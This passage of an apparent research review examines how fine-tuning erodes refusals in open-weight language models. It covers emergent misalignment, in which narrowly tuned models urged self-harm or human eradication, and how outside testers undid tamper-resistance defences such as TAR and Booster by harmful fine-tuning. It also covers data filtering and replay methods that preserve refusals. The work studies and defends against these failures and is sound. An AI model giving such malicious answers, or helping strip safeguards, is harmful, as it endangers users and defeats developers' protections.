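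Springer and colleagues compute the matrix for one desired behaviour at a time. For refusal, they would use harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. The few most sensitive directions form a small subspace, and movement within it quickly makes refusals less likely. Movement outside it has almost no effect.

Suppose the subspace has 80 dimensions in a model with 8 billion weights. If an update pointed in a random direction, the average share of its squared length inside the subspace would be 80 divided by 8 billion, or one part in 100 million. The part inside the subspace would be about one ten-thousandth of the update's length. An update from training on arithmetic would then be practically harmless. Real updates aren't random, but one could still expect training on a task unrelated to refusal to start in a direction almost entirely outside the subspace.

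### How the path bends

The theory's main idea is that a path can start off in a safe direction and then turn. Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path in which the weights always move straight down the slope *g* of the fine-tuning loss. Training time *t* is roughly the number of steps multiplied by their size. After a short time, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

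where *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, records how the slope for each weight changes as the weights move, and *O*(*t*³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as *t*³. If the slope stayed the same, only −*tg* would remain and the path would be straight. The term with *Hg* is the bend. Even if *g* misses the sensitive subspace entirely, *Hg* may point into it.

An example with two weights shows how fine-tuning can change a weight that controls refusals, even when the loss initially has zero slope for that weight. Suppose *a* affects only the new task, *s* affects both the task and refusals, and both start at zero. If the fine-tuning loss is −*a* − *as*, its slope at the start is −1 for *a* and 0 for *s*, so training first raises *a* alone. Once *a* is above zero, raising *s* also lowers the loss, so *s* begins to rise at a rate of about *a*. After a short time *t*, *a* is about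 *t* and *s* is about *t*²/2.

The damage to refusals grows with the square of that displacement, *s*. With a sensitivity of 9, the damage is ½ × 9 × *s*². At training time *t* = 0.1, *s* is 0.005 and the damage is about 0.00011. At *t* = 0.2, *s* is 0.02 and the damage is 0.0018. Doubling the training time multiplied the displacement by 4 and the damage by 16.

In general, displacement within the subspace grows as *t*², and the loss of refusal grows as displacement squared, so

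$$\text{loss of refusal} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Here γ measures how strongly the bend points into the subspace, after weighting by sensitivity. It is 3 in the two-weight example.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" when their alignment instability condition is met. The condition requires that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, that the initial slope is nearly perpendicular to them, and that the bend points into them with at least some minimum strength.

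The result is a lower bound for early training, so the real loss could grow faster. If the task's slope points partly into the subspace from the beginning, displacement grows as *t* and the loss as *t*², which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. The fourth-power law therefore applies to tasks that look safe at first. It also can't hold indefinitely, because the expansion is valid only close to the starting weights.

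The assumptions are fairly strong. The original model must give exactly the ideal probabilities for the behaviour in question, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. The training steps must be infinitely small, whereas real training uses finite steps and an optimiser that rescales them. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the bend must be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

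The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small enough. The bound then allows a loss of zero at the early times it is meant to describe. This problem doesn't arise in the two-weight example, where the loss depends only on *s*², and an extra condition might repair the general result. The law is a plausible account of how the damage could grow, but this proof doesn't establish it.

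### What the measurements support

The paper's experiments test only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominated. Some of this concentration would appear in any model, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they used 100 safety examples and 100 science questions on the same model. For safety, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 per cent of the sensitivity they counted, compared with 27 per cent for science.

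Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and calculated how much each final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for most of the datasets that made the models more harmful. Under LoRA, overlap and harmfulness had no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that LoRA's intruder dimensions may have made the original Fisher matrix a poor guide to the sensitive directions.

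A large overlap at the end of training could have come from a path that bent into the subspace or from one that headed there from the first step. To tell which, researchers would have to measure the bend or track the damage over time to see whether it follows *t*⁴. Springer and colleagues did neither, and they say measuring the bend would take too much computation. Not all fine-tuning in their study increased harmfulness, although they write that it did. On their harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems.

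Wang and colleagues did follow training over time, and their results suggest a different reason for sudden collapse. As Qwen3 8B trained on harmless data, its weights moved quickly towards the unsafe version and then slowed down. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving quickly, then dropped below 1 after they slowed. This shows that safety can collapse without the weights speeding up, if behaviour stays stable until they have moved a certain distance and then changes sharply. It doesn't refute the fourth-power law, because the direction they tracked isn't the Fisher subspace.

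Guo and colleagues also found that safety training made refusals roughly a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. The toy model shows why this might happen. Its *p*(1 − *p*) term falls from 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 to about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so a model that refuses with near certainty looks very stable. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity to changes in one set of last-layer weights had risen elevenfold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. A Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning can therefore make refusals look more stable than they will be once it begins.

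### Emergent misalignment

Besides reducing refusals, some narrow training makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming. Another model graded about 20 per cent of the answers as misaligned, against practically none from the original GPT-4o. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list examples in which the tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, and argued for eradicating humanity. The effect was weaker in open-weight models, including a 32-billion-weight Qwen model for programming.

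In the control experiments, training on secure code did not cause misalignment. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class, so the flaws alone weren't responsible. A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore distinct from a loss of refusals, though one dataset can cause both.

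Later work reproduced the effect widely in open-weight models. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and similar material. It appeared in models as small as half a billion weights, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 such datasets, using the same procedure throughout. They used 3,202 test items to score eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Two models could misbehave at nearly the same overall rate but in quite different ways.

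Narrow training on bad advice can weaken refusals almost as much as openly harmful data. In tests by Springer and colleagues, LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples of risky financial advice raised Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 4.71, close to the 4.89 it reached after 100 explicitly harmful examples. The researchers call this dataset "seemingly benign", but its answers are bad advice, so it belongs with the insecure code rather than the mathematics problems.

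Domingues and colleagues describe three competing kinds of explanation. The first is that the model already has something like a malicious character among the many it learned to imitate, and narrow training strengthens it. Several teams support this with evidence that a small number of internal directions control the behaviour. The second is that the model responds to the intent implied by the data. This fits the security-class control, in which identical code came with an innocent reason. The third attributes the effect to the training process itself. Each explanation has support from different models and datasets, and nobody has yet compared them under the same conditions. The first two may be compatible, because a sign of bad intent in the data could strengthen the malicious character.

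*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds two findings that suggest the model's earlier training influences emergent misalignment. Before any narrow fine-tuning, a model's internal activity on a test question could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Changing the schedule of training steps also didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved in general.

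### How often ordinary specialisation does this

Ordinary specialisation seems very unlikely to produce emergent misalignment when the training answers are good. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts, with good answers in place of bad ones, and these copies showed almost no emergent misalignment. Only the answers differed between the two versions, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself can have caused the effect.

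That result makes the boundary look clearer than it is. Domingues and colleagues also cite experiments that produced the effect with individually harmless material, such as unusual aesthetic preferences or facts that hint at a particular persona. Other teams produced it through reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat on harmless tasks. Researchers chose or built most of these cases to look for the effect, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

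Real data is also rarely clean. A company's code contains security flaws that nobody has noticed, and an archive of customer emails contains wrong advice. A business would most want to know whether a small proportion of such errors is enough to make a model broadly malicious. The matched copies don't settle this, because their answers were all good. None of these studies sampled models that people had specialised for actual work. Until one does, the best guess is that ordinary fine-tuning commonly weakens refusals but rarely produces a broadly malicious model.

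### How unstable the scores are

All of these comparisons depend on safety tests whose results can shift for trivial reasons. Fraser and colleagues evaluated 150 saved versions of their models on 440 unsafe requests, repeating each training run five times and changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. Results also varied more across five tests of one fine-tuned model than across five tests of the original. One version of the Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

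The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model less safe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Harmfulness also varied with the length of training. In their runs, it generally rose over the first two passes through the data and then fell, whereas in Fraser and colleagues' runs it stayed high or kept rising.

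Automatic judges also introduce errors. After Qwen3 4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of its replies judged harmful rose from 27 to 49 per cent. Many of its replies to harmful requests were single letters, the format it had just learned, and the judge marked a large number of them unsafe even though a reply such as "C" gives no help with a crime. Emergent misalignment scores also depend on how answers are graded. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which identical answers produced substantially different rates under another judge or another cut-off, so the 20 per cent for GPT-4o applies only to eight particular questions and one way of grading them.

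A nine-point swing between seeds is far too small to explain the largest effects, such as the gap between 2.6 and 71 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests. Their ranking also put five groups of examples in the right order in 10 of 12 settings, when a random ordering would be right in any one setting about once in 120 tries. Domingues and colleagues did only one training run per model and dataset, so any single result may be due to chance, but a pattern across eight models is much less likely to be.

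Small differences are less reliable. Bach and colleagues found that training on middling-gradient examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe responses from 3.2 to 4.9 per cent, which could easily be chance. Reassuring results are also uncertain. The rise from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' mathematics test amounts to about 33 more harmful replies out of 1,840, and a different seed or set of requests might have doubled or eliminated the increase.

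## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

A developer that publishes a model's weights may want the model's refusals to survive deliberate attempts to remove them. It has to build in that protection before release, because afterwards somebody else chooses the data, the method and how long to train. A hospital that downloads the model to specialise it, and wants it to keep refusing what the original refused, can protect those refusals throughout training because it runs the training itself.

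### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known attempt at the developer's problem is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The software makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for a number of steps, and measures how well the safeguard has held. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy should hold better. Over many rounds, this minimises

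$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{safe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated tampering. *L*_safe is high when the safeguard has failed, *L*_ability is high when the untampered model has lost ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between them. The second term is needed to penalise safeguards that work by ruining the model. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with random noise would give strong tamper resistance.

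An earlier method tried to keep the attacker's loss high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss then fell and stayed low. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the tampered copy to spread its probability widely over the possible next tokens. This eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

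They report that the resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 attacks. The team had not used many of these attacks in training, and added some of them to the tests because they had broken earlier versions.

Vaccine and VAA are simpler methods related to TAR. They train the model to keep refusing despite small disturbances to its internal activity or weights, rather than despite simulated fine-tuning.

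### Scrambling, slowing and self-destruction

Other defences try to leave less in the model that an attacker could use to restore harmful behaviour. Representation noising pushes the internal activity that harmful answers produce towards random noise. Circuit breaking trains LoRA corrections that preserve the network's activity on harmless text but make its activity on harmful text perpendicular to the original. For example, if the original activity was (1, 0), the new activity might be (0, 1), so a later layer that uses the first number would receive zero.

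In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress certain biological knowledge in models with 6.9 billion weights, with only minor losses in other abilities. But fine-tuning on harmless text unrelated to biology quickly brought the knowledge back. They quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Scrambling by fine-tuning may have the same weakness.

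Booster, another defence, tries to slow harmful learning. During safety training, it takes one simulated harmful step and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss (the loss on harmful answers):

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\right]$$

where θ′ is the weights after that step. A steep slope gives a large fall, so the penalty favours weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat and an attacker's first steps achieve little.

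A toy model shows why a flat start may delay an attacker only briefly. Suppose the probability of complying is σ(*ab* − 3), where *a* and *b* are weights and σ is the function defined earlier. If both weights start at 0.1, the model complies about 5 per cent of the time, and training it to comply with a step size of 0.5 takes the probability past one half at the eighth step. If both start at 0.001, the first gradient is a hundred times smaller, but the probability passes one half at the twentieth step, only twelve steps later. The delay is short because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so at first both grow by nearly half at every step.

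A few defences let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP, for example, simulates a harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary requests with a fixed error token. An attacker would get a model that doesn't refuse requests but gives useless answers.

### Tests by other teams

Casper and colleagues found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while tests by other researchers confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, for instance, 10,000 examples make 625 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Even so, Casper and colleagues report that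 outside testers have consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

TAR illustrates that damage. Hossain and colleagues' search for worst-case settings included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, all released by the defences' inventors. TAR's highest harmfulness score was the lowest of the five, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of the difference came from ignoring the requested answer format and the rest from wrong answers. Specific, convincing replies score higher for harmfulness, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may just be lower competence.

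Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, no better than guessing. The models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious tampering. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With the remaining four defences, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models.

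The defences looked better against a much weaker attack, which fine-tuned the model for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this case, it reduced Qwen3 8B's harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the same attack, models with the tuned defences still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. Booster might therefore protect a company with a few harmful examples in its data, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

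Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences, including Vaccine, VAA, Booster and CTRAP, to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful material for 3,375 steps at each of three step sizes. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the largest step size, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

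"More harmful than at release" covers even slight increases, the smallest of the 72 being 0.022. VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout for one model, Zephyr 7B, but the protection had lowered that model's score on a set of ability tests to 42.5 per cent before the attack, compared with 66.4 per cent for the ordinary Zephyr. On Qwen3 8B, VAA held harmfulness to 0.24 by the end of the run with the largest step size, but ability had fallen from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent, close to what guessing would score, so an attacker would have little use for the model. Each run used a single random seed, and the six defences did not include representation noising or TAR.

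### Why the original tests were too kind

Developers usually test their defences against one or a few kinds of fine-tuning, with settings they chose in advance. Zloczower and colleagues describe how Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and representation noising and found that changes in settings as minor as a different random seed overturned the original conclusions. A defence that trains against simulated attacks may also learn to resist attacks like those and little else. Li and colleagues likewise found that defences aimed at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another.

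Testers also choose the length of an attack arbitrarily, but after release the attacker decides how long to continue. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from older research on attacking AI systems, which holds that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Testers who stop at a fixed number of steps should therefore at least report whether harmfulness was still rising.

Hossain and colleagues' cap on lost ability rules out attacks that wreck the model, but a defence can wreck it too, as TAR partly did. Testers should therefore also measure the model's ability before any tampering.

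Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it difficult. Developers seldom publish evidence of how difficult it is. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All the defences so far start with a model that already knows the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and AISI, tried to prevent models from learning it. They pretrained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without documents related to biological threats.

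Their filter began with a list of technical terms. About 8 per cent of the pretraining documents contained enough of these terms to be flagged. The strictest version of the filter discarded all of them, harmless or not. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

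To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in weapons. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version and showed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

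O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The paper reports "substantial resistance" in the filtered models, which lasted more than ten times as long as in models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had undone circuit breaking, gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

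This fits the earlier evidence that changing a model's habits takes far less training than adding facts. Even so, adding these facts took only about 17 hours per attack on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at the H100 price quoted earlier. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data.

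The evaluation of data filtering avoided some of the mistakes of earlier ones. The attacks were long, and the team used both full fine-tuning and LoRA and checked general ability. But all four harmful runs used the same step size and texts, and the filtered models were weak for their size and had no instruction training. Hossain and colleagues studied only refusals, so their results are not evidence for or against filtering. The 10,000-step figure is promising, but it comes from the method's inventors, as did TAR's figure of "hundreds of steps", and outside testers overturned the claims for earlier defences. Another team still needs to attack a strong filtered model with settings of its own choosing.

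Filtering also works against only some dangers. It seems to remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, whose training data had been filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering for narrower scientific topics has also failed. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that overlap heavily with useful ones, as attacking computer systems does with defending them. This gap is serious because the worry about GLM-5.3 was its skill at cyberattacks.

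Teaching the model falsehoods did not strengthen the effect. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because even false biology helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

### When the knowledge comes from outside

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the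 text and fine-tuned the model.

This may matter less than it seems. Someone who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little. But a model can explain a paper to someone who couldn't follow it, or combine twenty papers into a plan. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, so a model with the filtered-out knowledge might also search better than one without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, so it is hard to say how much filtering would improve the safety of a model with web access.

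A developer could also avoid releasing a complete copy of the model, at least at first. It could keep some layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions. According to Casper and colleagues, encrypting a model so that it runs without revealing its weights is practical only for networks with tens of millions of weights. The models in these tests are hundreds of times larger.

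### Specialising a model without losing its refusals

The hospital's problem is much easier, because the person doing the training wants the safeguard to survive. The simplest remedy is to mix some harmful requests with refusals into the training data. Replay methods go further by using the original model's behaviour as a target. Dark experience replay (DER), for example, stores a set of harmful requests together with the scores *z* that the safety-trained model gave to each possible token. Fine-tuning then minimises

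$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\right]$$

where *f*_θ(*x*) is the current model's scores for a stored request *x*. The second term grows as the model moves away from its old answers to those requests.

A-GEM uses stored requests to correct the direction of each training step. Suppose the gradient for the new task is (3, −1) and the one for refusals is (0, 1). Their second entries have opposite signs, so a step for the task would make refusals worse. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and uses (3, 0) instead. It repeats the check at every step, so it can respond if training that was safe at first later starts to weaken refusals.

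Regularisation methods need no stored requests during training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here *F_i* is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight *i*. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the activations of the network's last hidden layer, measured on the new task's examples.

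Alssum and colleagues compared these methods on the harmless mathematics and programming tasks described earlier, using the version of Llama 2 7B that they had safety-trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and the score on the new task.

| Method | Unsafe after mathematics | Mathematics score | Unsafe after programming | Programming score |
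|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Merging with the safety-trained model | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

DER and A-GEM almost eliminated the damage. Their lower mathematics scores could be due to chance, since the test had only 500 problems, but every method scored below ordinary fine-tuning, so the methods probably reduce mathematics performance somewhat. EWC did badly, perhaps partly because it measures each weight's importance just after safety training, when Guo and colleagues found that refusals look unusually stable. It also treats each weight separately, so it misses combinations of weights that matter together.

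When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, simply mixing in safety examples reduced the share of unsafe responses from 76.7 per cent to 5.8. DER reduced it to 2.3 per cent, LwF to 2.7 and A-GEM to 16.6. When the harmful share of the data doubled, unsafe responses rose to 55.6 per cent with LwF but only 3.5 per cent with DER.

The main drawback of DER was needless refusals. After fine-tuning with DER on data that was one-tenth harmful, the model refused 14.4 per cent of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0 per cent with LwF and 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. This might be a nuisance in a hospital, where ordinary medical questions about overdoses or poisons can sound dangerous.

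DER doesn't need many examples. Alssum and colleagues used 250 for the mathematics task, and cutting this to 50 raised the unsafe share only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. Someone with an open-weight model doesn't need the developer's safety data, because they can record the original model's scores on harmful requests before fine-tuning. DER may lower the unsafe share by fewer percentage points in commercial models, whose refusals seem to survive mathematics training better than those of the model Alssum and colleagues used.

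Bach and colleagues preserved refusals without using any safety examples, by leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients. They trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks in turn. After ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6 per cent of the model's answers were unsafe. Training on only the fifth of each batch with the most typical gradients reduced this to 6.0 per cent. Training on a random fifth reduced it to 11.8 per cent, so nearly half of the improvement came from using less data. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients cut unsafe answers to 3.0 per cent, but lowered the average task score from 58.1 to 56.3.

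A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can apply any of these methods to every customer's job, whether or not the customer wants it. With open weights, whoever runs the training can leave out the safety examples or set the penalty to zero. Even if a hospital preserves the refusals perfectly when it fine-tunes a model, and then shares the model, the next person to download it can remove them as easily as from the original.

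## How far one round of fine-tuning moves a model

A developer can measure how far a fine-tuned model has moved from the original by comparing the two models' weights, the probabilities they give to the same answers, or their scores on tasks the original could already do. These measures often give different results, so a model can look almost unchanged on one and badly altered on another.

### Weights, outputs and abilities

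The simplest distance between two sets of weights is the Euclidean norm. Subtract the old weights from the new ones, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Larger models tend to have larger norms, so researchers usually divide by the norm of the original weights, one layer or block at a time:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

If training changes a layer's weights from 3 and 4 to 3.03 and 4.04, the difference has a norm of 0.05 and the original weights have a norm of 5, so the relative change is 0.01.

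Researchers usually measure the change in a model's outputs by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on a chosen set of prompts. They measure lost abilities by the drop in scores on tests unrelated to the new training. A large drop is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a single round. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives scores for three models before and after supervised training on mathematics. Qwen2.5 3B's average on six unrelated tests fell from 47.3 to 41.1 per cent, with a ten-point drop in following instructions. Its average mathematics score also fell by a point, although it solved slightly more problems when it had several attempts at each. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B's average on the unrelated tests rose from 41.6 to 43.3 per cent, with gains of about five points on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning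 and a loss of three on TruthfulQA.

Distance in weights is a poor guide to such losses because old abilities, like refusals, are far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the damage from a small change Δ as

$$\text{rise in the old loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\,\kappa$$

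where κ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss on the old data bends upwards in the direction of the change. There is no term for the slope because long pretraining has made the slope nearly zero. Suppose one model moves a distance of 1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.01, and another moves 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 10. The first model's old loss rises by 0.005 and the second's by 0.05, so a tenth of the distance does ten times the damage.

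*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) shows the same thing in real models. The researchers used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train only selected parts of LoRA corrections to Qwen2.5 models. When they picked those parts at random, the weights changed by a similar amount but the models' predictions hardly changed.

### How small the weight changes are

Even a developer's entire post-training usually changes the weights by only a few per cent. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of eight model families. The average relative change per block was below 0.05 in six of them. It was 0.006 for Mistral v0.3 and between 0.110 and 0.156 for Llama 3.2, whose larger change the paper attributes to heavier reinforcement learning. The changes are also widespread. In Qwen2.5 7B, post-training left only 2 of the 339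 weight arrays unchanged.

One round of further training can move a model less than that. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used a similar ratio on two Qwen2.5 models and found changes of about 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0035 to 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning.

The changes are also highly redundant. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) took the differences between fine-tuned models and their bases, set 90 or even 99 per cent of them to zero at random, and scaled up the rest to compensate. With 90 per cent removed, for example, the remaining changes are multiplied by ten, which keeps each layer's output about the same on average. The models performed about as well as before. In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded only whether each weight went up or down, with one shared size of change for each matrix. That takes one bit per weight, so the changes to a 7-billion-weight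 model shrink from 14 gigabytes to less than one. The method worked with little loss of performance on models of up to 70 billion weights.

These results hold best for light fine-tuning. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) notes that the one-bit tests covered only chat models, and *DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports that randomly dropping changes fails when the changes are large or too high a share of them is dropped. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *D-QRELO* that training on more data makes the changes larger and harder to compress. A change that compresses well isn't necessarily minor, since one bit per weight was enough to turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

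### The weights that reinforcement learning leaves alone

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, including 86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

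The changed weights were spread through almost every matrix, and the changes had nearly full rank, whereas a LoRA correction has low rank. In two cases the researchers repeated the training on only these weights and froze the rest. More than 90 per cent of the resulting weights matched those from ordinary training, and the test scores were as good or better.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most models store their weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears when the software rounds the result. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008 to change its stored value. A typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003, so the stored value would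 change only after about 26 steps in the same direction, and only if the software kept a more precise copy of the weight in the meantime.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit weights. The models performed just as well, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, removed most of the sparsity by taking larger steps. They also recounted the unchanged weights using a threshold suited to the number format, and found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

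Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that began from the same model but used different data and methods. Of the weights in one block that changed in either of two runs, about 58 per cent changed in both, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance. They argue that the shape of the pretrained network steers the updates away from its strongest directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two such models were nearly perpendicular. Both findings can be true, because two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts.

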